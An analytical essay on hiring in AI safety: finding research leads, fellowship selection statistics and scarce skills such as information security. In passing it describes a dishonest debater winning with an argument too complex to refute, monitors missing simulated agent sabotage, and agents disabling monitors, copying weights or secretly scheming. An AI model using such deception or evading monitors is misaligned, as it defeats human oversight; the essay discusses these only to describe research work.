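An organization needs a new research lead when none of its senior researchers can take on another junior. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers in the field what they look for. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the lead they want as someone who can take a study from a vague question to publication, which means scoping the question, choosing methods, organizing the work and explaining the results to different audiences. A lead should also ask questions that open up directions for other people to work on.

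A strong junior researcher can often run experiments as well as a senior one, but senior researchers are better at deciding what to study and working out what an unexpected result means. Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave 80,000 Hours an example in 2026. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who worked on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that honesty is the winning strategy.

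Barnes tested debate with people, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Whenever she found a trick that let the dishonest side win, she changed the rules to stop it and tried again. Eventually she found one that nobody could stop. The dishonest debater made an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the mistake, and the judge had no reason to reject it. A junior researcher told to make debate work might have kept adjusting the rules. Employers want leads with the judgement to recognize that the problem lay in the method itself and that this was worth knowing.

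### Recognizing a research lead

A list of publications shows which questions someone worked on, but not who chose them. An employer can ask who proposed each project, what the alternatives were, and which ideas the candidate gave up and why. Co-authors can confirm the answers. The employer can also ask two or three people the candidate has supervised whether they now choose their own projects.

References are harder to use for candidates from outside the field, such as a professor of statistics or an engineer from a bank, because the colleagues whose judgement employers trust have usually never worked with them. Employers learn more by asking a referee to compare the candidate with other named researchers than by relying on general praise.

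The best test of a senior candidate is probably a paid trial on a problem that nobody has scoped. Some employers suggested four-week trials to MATS Research because these would let them assess four or five times as many people as they can now, though the trials would produce less research. Few senior people can leave a job for four weeks, so their trials may have to be limited to a week.

In a work trial, an organization might give candidates data showing that its monitoring system misses a third of an AI agent's simulated attempts at sabotage, and ask what two engineers should do about it over the next three months. A strong junior researcher might propose several improvements to the monitor and test one of them. A research lead might first examine the missed attempts, notice that half of them could never have done any damage, and propose fixing the test instead. Candidates should be able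 to ask staff questions during the trial, because otherwise it favours people who already know what the organization finds interesting.

### How many seniors the field can have

At a rough guess, a researcher needs six years to choose several questions and find out how they turned out. Anyone with six years' experience of AI safety in 2026 had to be in the field by 2020, when it was very small. McAleese counted 604 technical full-time equivalents in 2025. If that number had grown by 16 to 26 percent a year, it would have been about 190 to 290 in 2020, or about 230 at his fitted growth rate of 21 percent.

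Some of those people have left technical safety work since, and others are good researchers who will never want to lead. Nobody has measured either group, so this table uses a wide range of guesses and treats each full-time equivalent as one person:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in 2020 | 190 | 230 | 290 |
| Share who leave each year | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Still in the field in 2026 | 50 | 120 | 210 |
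| Share of these who can lead research | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Research leads with six years' experience | 12 | 60 | 160 |

If the technical workforce grew by another 21 percent after McAleese's count, it had about 730 people in 2026. In the middle case, 60 leads could closely supervise three juniors each, or 180 people, about a quarter of the workforce. McAleese's list probably misses many people, but if it misses the same proportion in both years, the ratio of leads to everyone else stays the same.

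Fast growth is one cause of the shortage. If a share *a* of staff leave each year and the field grows at an annual rate *g*, the share with at least six years' experience is ((1 − *a*) / (1 + *g*))^6. With 10 percent leaving each year, that share is 53 percent with no growth, 17 percent with 21 percent annual growth and 7 percent with 40 percent annual growth. Spending more money now cannot increase the number of people who started in 2020, so any additional supervisors must either have less experience or have gained it outside the field.

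Researchers willing to mentor may be less scarce than employers suggest. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to MATS from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for fellows. The number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. But MATS mentors get a fellow's help without paying a salary, so some of the would-be mentors may be people no employer would trust to lead a team.

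### Four sources of research leads

An employer can promote its own juniors or recruit from universities, the technology industry or other sciences. Nobody seems to have measured how long each kind of recruit takes to start leading safety research, so the times here are rough estimates:

| Source | Change in pay | Time before leading safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | A rise | Several years |
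| Professors | Usually a rise at a lab, none if they stay at their university | Months if they work on machine learning, longer if they don't |
| Machine learning researchers from industry | Little change at a lab, often a large cut at a nonprofit | Days to a year, depending on how well they know safety research |
| Scientists from other fields | A rise for many recent PhDs, a cut for some established scientists | A year or more, perhaps less for theory |

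Promoting from within is the safest way to fill a senior role because the employer has already seen the person work. It is also the slowest, and it depends on existing senior researchers having time to teach.

Professors have spent years choosing questions and supervising students. A professor who moves a university group into safety research adds a supervisor and several juniors at once, and a funder may only have to pay for the students and computing. Labs can offer far more money and hire quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor, began a term as director of a research centre there in July 2026 and had joined Anthropic by August (Social Science Space, 2026). He already knew the company because he had been a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it, since January (Anthropic, 2026). His job is in policy, so his move doesn't show how soon a computer science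 professor could lead a safety team.

For researchers from industry, pay is the main obstacle. Even the best-paid place in the MATS Residency, at $285,000, pays $65,000 less than Anthropic's minimum for a research engineer. A fellowship pays even less, at $15,000 for 12 weeks, and may not lead to a job. An engineer on $350,000 would earn about $81,000 in that time. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, an essay on mid-career recruitment, says it is unreasonable to expect established people to accept such terms.

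Someone who already knows the subject can be useful almost at once, while an engineer who has spent ten years on advertising systems would need much longer. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes working in AI and machine learning for ten years, during which he led OpenAI's Reflection Team and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, before he took his first government job. Within days of arriving in 2024, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

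Recruiting an experienced safety researcher from another employer doesn't add anyone to the field. In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its Head of Preparedness, a post that had attracted attention for its unusually high pay, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Anthropic may then have had to replace him.

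Scientists from other fields know how to do research, but not which questions in AI safety are worth asking. Kidd, who has a physics PhD, recalls a warning in his first month that he took to mean his degree did not qualify him for safety research. He became a manager and field-builder, which suggests that scientists can be valuable without leading research. The MATS fellowship and its extension together last nine to 15 months, which is a reasonable guide to how long a scientist might need to start choosing good experiments.

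Theory may be quicker to enter because it relies more on mathematics and less on experience with large models. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to hire mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work on subjects such as learning theory and computational complexity.

Organizations can also give their existing leads more time for research by hiring managers to take over budgets and staffing. Kidd points out that many successful founders in AI safety spend much of their time on research, and those founders may have to run an organization as well. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has recently recruited senior managers from outside. Its new president, Devin Kim, is a former leader at the AI company xAI (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*). In June 2026 it also appointed Phil Lau, a former Google executive with nearly 20 years' experience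 of building organizations, to run operations (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

### Labs, nonprofits or government

Research leads are scarce, so where they work matters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at the labs should leave and join governments. He thinks the labs have reached diminishing returns, because colleagues would take over some of a departing researcher's work, while a government or nonprofit would gain someone it badly needs. He accepts that everyone leaving at once would probably be bad.

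Irving's argument is stronger if the labs have plenty of safety researchers. McAleese counts 85 at the labs, or one in seven of the technical workforce, which doesn't seem like too many. Glass.ai's count of 373 fits the argument better, though not all of those people would be candidates for these posts.

Irving also thinks government offers opportunities that labs do not. AISI's researchers can work with national security officials and advise on policy, and other governments listen to them. He found that foreign officials took research by nonprofits such as METR more seriously when AISI presented it alongside its own. In TIME's 2024 article *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that even labs that want to put safety before economic pressures cannot easily do so.

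When he left DeepMind, Irving still believed that most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a lab. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". Labs naturally prefer research that needs their own models and computing power. He thinks this preference, along with culture and some groupthink, has left them with a narrow range of strategies. Independent groups could try other strategies.

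Kidd instead compares founders and field-builders with researchers at any kind of organization. He argues that a good founder can recruit and train many people, but the field gives researchers more status and pay, so people who could start organizations become researchers rather than founders. Kidd admits that his post contains "a lot of hot takes" and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. His argument supports leaving a lab to start a nonprofit, but it is little help in deciding whether to leave one for a research job at an existing nonprofit.

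The labs do not seem to have answered Irving directly, but there is a good case for staying at a lab. He agrees that work needing full-scale reinforcement learning, or complete access to the internals of the most capable models, is easiest to do inside an AI company. A research lead there can also change a model before its release, and several junior researchers may lose their supervisor if the lead leaves.

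Much of the disagreement is about how hard it will be to make AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. Irving says that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behavior would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. If he was right, senior researchers are most useful at the companies that train the models.

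Irving expects a sharp change when models surpass the people supervising them, so he trusts experiments on today's systems less. He recalls a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that newer models generalize better, but he doesn't want to rely on that. If he is right, research leads outside the labs could do a lot with mathematical theory and small experiments, which don't require a frontier model.

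Irving recruits for AISI and helps run a nonprofit that will need senior staff, so he would benefit if people took his advice. The kind of work a researcher does is probably a better guide than a general rule. An interpretability researcher who needs the newest model's weights loses a lot by leaving a lab, while a theorist loses little. Asking each employer who would otherwise get the job also helps.

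### Experienced people trying to enter

If senior people have to come from outside the field, how employers treat them matters. The 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* averaged 15 years' experience. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change, and seven had reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable. They came from fields such as technology, law, government, healthcare and communications, and many wanted management or operations jobs, so their experiences are only indirect evidence about research leads.

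Their main complaint was that they could not tell what employers wanted. Nine did not know which signs of ability counted. One was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what sort of project would impress an employer. In eight accounts, the interviewers were still learning to judge the kind of work they were hiring for, and some were early in their own careers.

The interviews with employers partly support these complaints. Three organizations said they struggled to judge qualifications from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about applicants' values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events applicants had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary.

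But employers also have reason to be wary of impressive CVs. One organization found that candidates with strong operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials. The person who did best had a less obviously suitable background, but set good priorities and showed independent judgement. This is better evidence for using work trials than for hiring insiders.

Employers told BlueDot that they would accept a strong record from another field, provided the applicant had thought seriously about the risks from AI. BlueDot concludes that lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommends its own free 30-hour course, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The claim that experienced people often fail because they don't know the field is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared how well hires from other fields perform with how well insiders do.

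People also disagree about how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety. The essay on mid-career recruitment suggests a week of reading and a weekend workshop. A reader replied that this might be enough for someone in operations, but that most people need help to learn a new way of seeing the world. The interviewers' earlier article describes a senior professional with no background in the field who learned enough within weeks to make a large difference in a job dealing with outside institutions. Employers in that article disagreed about whether a research manager could learn enough as quickly.

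Research leads especially need to know what others have tried, because they can't choose a good question without that knowledge. An employer can find out whether a candidate lacks knowledge or judgement by paying them to read and talk with staff for two weeks before setting the trial problem. More reading may be enough for a candidate who still proposes work that others have done but reasons well about it. It is unlikely to help someone who knows the earlier work and still can't choose between ten possible projects.

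## Choosing among many junior applicants

Research leads are scarce, but fellowships turn away most of the juniors who apply. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a forum guide, collects rates for other programmes:

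| Programme | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|
| SPAR, part-time and online (autumn 2025) | About 20%, for people who applied to three to five projects |
| MATS (summer 2026) | 5.7% |
| Other full-time fellowships | 3–10%, the guide's estimate |
| Anthropic's fellowship (autumn 2025) | At most 1.6% (32 of more than 2,000) |

Many fellowships accept under 3 percent of applicants, below the guide's range, and some still leave places unfilled. Anthropic's rate is second-hand and may be out of date, because the company has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and its later cohorts were probably larger. Neither Astra nor OpenAI, whose first safety fellowship began in September 2026, seems to have published how many people applied.

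Low acceptance rates can make the surplus of applicants look larger than it is, because one person may apply to ten programmes and be rejected by nine or all ten. The rate also depends on whether a programme counts everyone who applied or only those who reached a later stage. MATS, for example, made offers to 16 percent of the 804 people who reached its last stage.

### More fellows than jobs

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to the field, cites Weronika Żurek's forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from fellowships in 2026. If the workforce, which McAleese counts at 1,100 full-time equivalents, grows by 17 to 40 percent in a year, it will add 187 to 440 jobs. If 10 percent of staff also leave that year, employers will need roughly 300 to 550 recruits. There would then be about four to eight graduates for each opening,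 and experienced people will take many of the openings.

The gap would remain even if the field were larger than McAleese's list. At the same rates, a field of 3,000 people would have about 800 to 1,500 openings a year. With three cohorts a year, MATS could by itself fill all the openings in the lowest estimate.

Some of the surplus is double counting, since the forum guide tells beginners to expect several part-time fellowships before a full-time one. Other fellows presumably return to a degree or an existing job, or do research on a grant. A few work on making AI more capable. Three alumni in a MATS survey put themselves in that category, two of them working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

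### The claim that 80 percent stay

The 80 percent rate that MATS and others report can't hold for all fellowships, at least if it refers to jobs. If 80 percent of 2,000 fellows found safety jobs every year, 1,600 people would be hired annually, which is more than McAleese's entire count.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) gives an early version of the figure, based on a survey of people from the first four MATS cohorts. Of the 72 who answered, 78 percent were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent as independent researchers. The response rate was 46 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

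A second alumni survey, from 2025, has the same weakness. The unsigned analysis treats the results as an upper limit because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Its summary also gives the share of alumni at AI safety organizations as 50 to 80 percent or more, but its table shows 83 to 100 percent for every cohort (MATS).

Chris Clay reached a similar figure, 80 percent, with a different method, using more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, he estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, and says he judged quickly and subjectively who was working in AI safety. People who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship on their profile, which would push the figure up.

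According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort are now in full-time safety roles. The announcement on CEA's forum gave a planned cohort of around 20 fellows, so this may be about 16 people. The audit found that LASR Labs published its 90 percent figure only in recruitment posts, and that the Talos Fellowship published its 70 percent figure (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot, whose courses are much shorter, claims that 25 percent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term.

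Even an accurate placement rate would not show how much a fellowship had helped. None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published a comparison with rejected applicants. At MATS, 30 percent of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Kidd replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into safety careers sooner. He also cited a survey in which 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

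Programmes could check this cheaply by following the applicants who only just missed a place. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose 18 months later 80 percent of the 126 people with offers worked in AI safety, against 60 percent of those on the list. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. A ten-point gap easily could, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts to detect a difference that small. Some people on the list will have joined another fellowship, and for them the comparison is between MATS and that fellowship.

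### What each step of selection costs and predicts

The usual way to judge a selection method is to compare applicants' scores with how well they do later. MATS can do this for three cohorts, using the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme.

The application form takes a programme little effort to read, especially at MATS, where a language model now does the first screening and scoring. Completing it can take applicants much longer than they expect. MATS advertises one to two hours, but *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records one applicant spending four hours on the general form and another 13 on applications to particular mentors.

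The application and a coding test together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts (MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*). These correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows in the comparison, so some of the fit is chance. With 60 fellows, seven pieces of information unrelated to the ratings would explain about 12 percent of the variation on average. But only people who got in have ratings, so applications might predict better across the full range of applicants.

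That second problem matters most for the coding test, which takes about two hours and requires little staff time. A randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 (MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*). The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

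This is reasonable advice about ranking good applicants, but the evidence for dropping the test altogether is weaker. A fellow with a poor coding score probably got in because of some other strength, such as excellent research, which would also raise the mentor's rating. The test could therefore be useless for ranking fellows and still identify applicants who can't do the work. MATS could check this by admitting a few low scorers who look average in other respects.

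MATS also tried a test of research taste. It improved predictions of which applicants mentors would rank, but by so little that the improvement could be chance (MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*). There are no ratings yet to show whether applicants who scored well on the test became better researchers.

Interviews take more staff time. If two interviewers spent half an hour with each of the 519 people whom MATS mentors invited to a test or interview, the interviews would take 519 staff hours. Research on hiring generally favours structured interviews over free conversation. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. But Żurek concludes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance.

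For two years, a student group at Yale scored its interviews with applicants to a discussion programme. It found no evidence that the scores predicted how engaged participants later became (*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*), and then admitted everyone it interviewed. Engagement with a student group is not the same as doing a job well, so the result is a better reason to check interview scores against later outcomes than to doubt interviews for research posts.

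Work trials are the selection method most like the job itself. One applicant recorded spending three hours on MATS's work test, while some employers want trials that would take each candidate four weeks. MATS (2026) found almost no correlation between application scores and results on a take-home task, though only people with high application scores took it. The task may have measured something that application forms miss, or its results may have been mostly noise. Mentors' ratings of the summer 2026 fellows should help settle this.

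A fellowship is itself a long work trial. At Anthropic, fellows get four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, and over 35 percent of past fellows have joined the company full time. That works out to about $170,000 in computing for each person hired ($60,000 / 0.35), before stipends and mentors' time. More than 65 percent of fellows have also published their work, so the company gets research from people it doesn't hire.

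A reference takes little of the applicant's time and perhaps half an hour of the referee's. In the one MATS cohort with suitable data, mentors gave the 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Fellows with a reference from an academic in AI or machine learning were rated slightly lower than those without one. Knowing that a reference came from a safety organization did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings once reviewers' other scores were taken into account (MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*).

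This result concerns where referees work, not what they write, so employers may still be right to value a detailed reference from someone they trust. But it suggests that programmes should not favour applicants just for knowing someone in the field. Programmes would also save effort by asking for references only at the end. Two references for each of the 189 people whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 would mean 378 letters instead of over 4,400.

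Mentors' ratings are also imperfect. Fellows rated highly on one quality tend to be rated highly on all, which suggests that mentors mostly record a general impression. The audit cites a senior researcher who compared early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

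### How many of the best applicants get in

A moderate correlation leaves room for many mistakes when a programme accepts very few people. Suppose that 2,000 people apply for 60 places, or 3 percent, and that selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. The calculation assumes that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution: each has the familiar bell curve, and the relation between them is equally strong at every level. This table shows how many of the 60 applicants who would perform best get one of the 60 places:

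| Correlation between score and performance | Of the best 60, number admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 2 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 21 | 35% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the programme rejects four in five of the best applicants, so a rejection is weak evidence about any one strong applicant. Selection is still far better than a lottery, since the average person admitted would outperform about 87 percent of applicants.

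The real share could be lower. According to the unsigned analysis, applications help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking those near the top is "largely guesswork". If so, the correlation among the strongest applicants is below 0.5, and the normal distribution overstates how well selection works.

A programme can reduce early mistakes by rejecting fewer applicants in the first round. In the same example, 43 percent of the best 60 applicants score in the top 10 percent, and 81 percent score in the top 36 percent, which is about the share that MATS passed to its last stage. The programme can then reserve its expensive interviews and work tests for this larger group. It still has to choose 60 people from the group, so letting more applicants through helps only if the later steps add new information.

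### Whether to encourage more people to apply

People have argued about whether to encourage applicants since at least early 2019, when an anonymous job-seeker on the Effective Altruism Forum described a year of applying to effective altruism organizations. Critics of encouragement have a stronger case now that there are thousands of rejections. If one applicant's recorded hours are typical, applicants spent about 20,800 hours on the forms, mentor applications and work tests for MATS's summer 2026 round. That is around 11 years of full-time work, or 165 hours for each offer.

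*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, based on letters from more than 20 organizations, warns that repeated rejections can drive motivated people out of the field. A commenter on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* likewise listed demotivation as a downside of making many applications that are unlikely to succeed.

The post comes from a fellowship programme and argues that low odds put too many people off applying. Its calculator compares the value of a place with the time spent applying. The average MATS applicant would spend about nine and a half hours, because most leave before the later stages. At £20 an hour, that time is worth £190, so with a 5.7 percent chance of success, it makes sense to apply if the applicant values a place at more than about £3,300. Many people would value a funded fellowship at more than that.

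An applicant's chance may be very different from 5.7 percent. Even among those who reached the last stage at MATS, mentors ranked almost nobody whose application score was in the lowest tenths. Applicants with such low scores would be better off learning early that they have little chance, and a programme can tell them sooner by using a short first form and deciding quickly.

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours makes the strongest appeal to keep applying, asking people who could work on AI safety to make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She believes that AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, and that organizations doing important work can't find the right staff. She admits that applicants may hear nothing back and that people reasonably often give up once they see how much work a career change takes, but she thinks the stakes justify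 trying anyway.

In the example with 60 places, doubling the pool to 4,000 similar people would raise the average performance of those admitted by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Raising the correlation between selection scores and performance from 0.5 to 0.6 would add about 0.23 with no extra applicants, though this may be hard to achieve. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 across four MATS cohorts, despite a partial change in how the programme reviewed applications.

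The calculation assumes that the new applicants resemble the old ones, but Rodriguez is partly addressing different people. One of her examples had run operations for about 15 years, and experienced managers are scarcer than junior researchers. Reaching more of these managers could be well worth the rejections. Juniors need months of training before they are much use, so an appeal that mostly brings more students to research fellowships would add little, particularly if time is as short as Rodriguez believes.

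Programmes could also make better use of people who have already applied. ML4Good, which runs short introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It invites overqualified applicants to teach and points others to a more suitable track. The Horizon Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington with expenses paid. Fellowships could go further and pass applicants they narrowly reject to each other's final rounds, with the applicants' consent. They may not trust each other's judgement enough to do this, but a programme with empty places could start by interviewing ten people from another programme's waiting list.

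## Identifying the scarcest technical skills

Information security experience appears to be the scarcest of the technical skills that AI safety employers ask for. A field can be short of security engineers even while it turns away thousands of junior researchers. The evidence is incomplete, because nobody seems to have published how long jobs requiring any of these skills stay open.

Employers may advertise a common job often and fill it within weeks, so the number of advertisements means little without the time to fill, relative pay and the number of trained people. In this invented example, counting advertisements would point to the wrong skill:

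| | Running experiments | Securing computing clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Posts advertised in a year | 120 | 20 |
| Average time to fill | 1 month | 9 months |
| Posts open on a typical day | 10 | 15 |
| Rise in pay beyond that in similar jobs | None | 15% |
| Qualified people looking for such a job | 400 | 8 |

The third row multiplies the posts advertised by the time to fill in years (120 × 1/12 = 10 and 20 × 9/12 = 15). Employers advertise six times as many posts for running experiments as for security, but more security posts than experiment posts are open on any given day. Time to fill can also mislead on its own, because an employer with an eight-month hiring process takes eight months to fill even an easy post.

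The five kinds of technical worker compared here often contribute to the same project. One example is a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage:

| Worker | Task | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental researcher | Find out within two weeks whether the monitor misses sabotage spread over many small steps | Machine learning courses, then a fellowship or research job |
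| Production engineer | Add the monitor to a product with millions of users without slowing it noticeably | Several years of building large systems in industry |
| Security specialist | Stop the agent from switching off the monitor or copying the model's weights | Several years in security, plus knowledge of how AI companies run their computers |
| Evaluation builder | Create a test that gives the agent realistic chances to misbehave but no access to real systems | Software engineering and experimental design |
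| Theorist | Work out when a weak monitor can reliably check a more capable agent | Advanced mathematics or computer science, then years of choosing problems |

### Half of the labs' posts

Żurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed the AI safety and security posts that 80,000 Hours put on its job board between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026. They came from 540 organizations. 80,000 Hours gives each post tags for its most important skills, and 314 of the 645 posts at AI labs had the information security tag. The labs in this count are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Subtracting their posts from the total shows how unusual they are:

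| Skill tag | Posts at labs | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 49% | 12% |
| Software engineering | 39% | 17% |
| Research | 37% | 44% |

The board lists only AI safety and security posts that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, so it doesn't follow that half of all jobs at the labs are in security. A job protecting model weights qualifies, while a job improving a chatbot's memory usually would not. If 80,000 Hours chose posts differently, security's share of the listings would change even if the labs hired the same people.

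The data also omit pay and how long jobs take to fill. Some posts cover several hires, and employers may advertise the same vacancy more than once. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which uses data from 2023 and 2024, warns that the board may understate demand for senior people because employers often don't advertise those jobs. The analysis is good evidence that labs regularly look for security staff, but it doesn't show whether they struggle to find them.

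### Researchers who run experiments

Employers told MATS in both 2024 and 2025 that they wanted iterators, who run experiments, but most research fellowships teach this skill. At least 2,000 fellows are expected to graduate in 2026, so beginners with this skill are plentiful. Any shortage is of people who can run experiments without much help, and recent vacancies at OpenAI give some idea of what labs expect from them.

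The vacancies are on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with extreme risks from the company's models. The *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role, open in August 2026 at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, involves developing new safeguards and the evaluations to test them. OpenAI looks for at least two years in AI safety, four years of research engineering and a relevant degree. Someone who has just finished a first fellowship would rarely have all three.

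OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* role offered the same pay in late May but had very different criteria. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable versions of themselves, which then do the same. OpenAI wanted an "exceptional technical executor" with research taste, and listed earlier work in the area only as a bonus. The researcher would have to turn a vague aim, such as preparing for future security threats, into a project that could start immediately, such as building monitors for data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data).

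Such open requirements give experienced outsiders a chance. *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours' summary of what hiring managers want, similarly tells readers that they don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill set. But it appeared in a newsletter encouraging people to apply, and "exceptional" can be a harder standard to meet than four years of experience.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* predicted that the salary would put pressure on competitors, but the salary was not unusual. Anthropic has advertised up to $500,000 for a research engineer, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offered $310,000 to $460,000 in January for a more general post on the same team.

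By mid-October OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for the self-improvement post, a 29 percent increase in the minimum, and had added London as a location. The advertisement's example of a project was now testing monitors for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That the post was still open after five months, and at higher pay, suggests a shortage. But OpenAI may have filled it once and kept recruiting, since the team might have to grow rapidly, according to the advertisement, or it may have decided to look for more senior people. Data on pay for similar jobs outside safety would help to distinguish these explanations.

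### Putting safety measures into products

A successful experiment is only part of making a product safer. A monitor that catches 95 percent of simulated sabotage and wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000 could make a good paper, but in a product whose agents take 50 million actions a day, it would interrupt about 50,000 harmless ones. An engineer has to reduce the false alarms without missing more sabotage, while keeping delays short and the product working well.

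Labs mostly give this implementation work to their existing engineers. It requires senior software engineering skills, which MATS Research found people usually gain over years in industry. It also requires knowledge of the company's own systems and standards, which an equally good engineer from outside would first have to learn.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company temporarily redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

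A lab can therefore move many more engineers to safety work within weeks if it is willing to delay its products, so its shortage of safety engineers is partly a choice about priorities. A nonprofit with eight staff has no product engineers to reassign and would have to recruit.

The division between research and implementation is less clear in practice. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), advertised in March at $295,000 to $445,000, is a research job by title but includes building safeguards into OpenAI's products and keeping them fast. OpenAI wants strong software engineering skills, experience with deep learning, and significant experience designing and testing safeguards for advanced AI. The self-improvement team also alternates between experiments and changes to the models that customers use. Experienced engineers from outside may therefore find implementation work advertised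 as research.

Fellowships could teach some of the missing skills. Employers suggested to MATS that fellows share a computing cluster and a large codebase, and submit their changes for others to review. Fellows would learn to navigate a system they had not built, which also helps with research at a lab. But a few months of this can't replace years in industry. For an employer with an urgent vacancy, teaching an experienced engineer about AI safety is probably quicker than teaching a new researcher to maintain a large production system.

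### Information security since April 2026

As part of its spring effort, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Someone doing this work has to know which connections researchers need, because blocking the wrong one can stop a training run.

Of the 314 security posts at labs in Żurek's analysis, 129 (41 percent) also had the software engineering tag, while only 52 had the research tag. Labs seem to want people who can build secure systems more than people who study security. Żurek notes that AI safety career advice and training do not usually emphasize information security, so the field trains few of its own specialists. It has to compete with banks, technology companies and other employers for the rest. The number of posts, the lack of training and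 this competition all suggest a shortage, though none shows how long labs take to hire.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The job board data end a month earlier, so the strong demand they show cannot be a reaction to Mythos.

Because of the model, checking and fixing software flaws now takes more time than finding them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by late May the model had found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed the rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some that nobody had checked, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because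 they needed more time.

The number of fixes was low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced repairs. Even so, people who can judge which flaws matter and repair them safely are now more valuable than people who can only find them. Most of this work is on other people's software, but labs use a lot of open-source code and face the same problem in their own systems.

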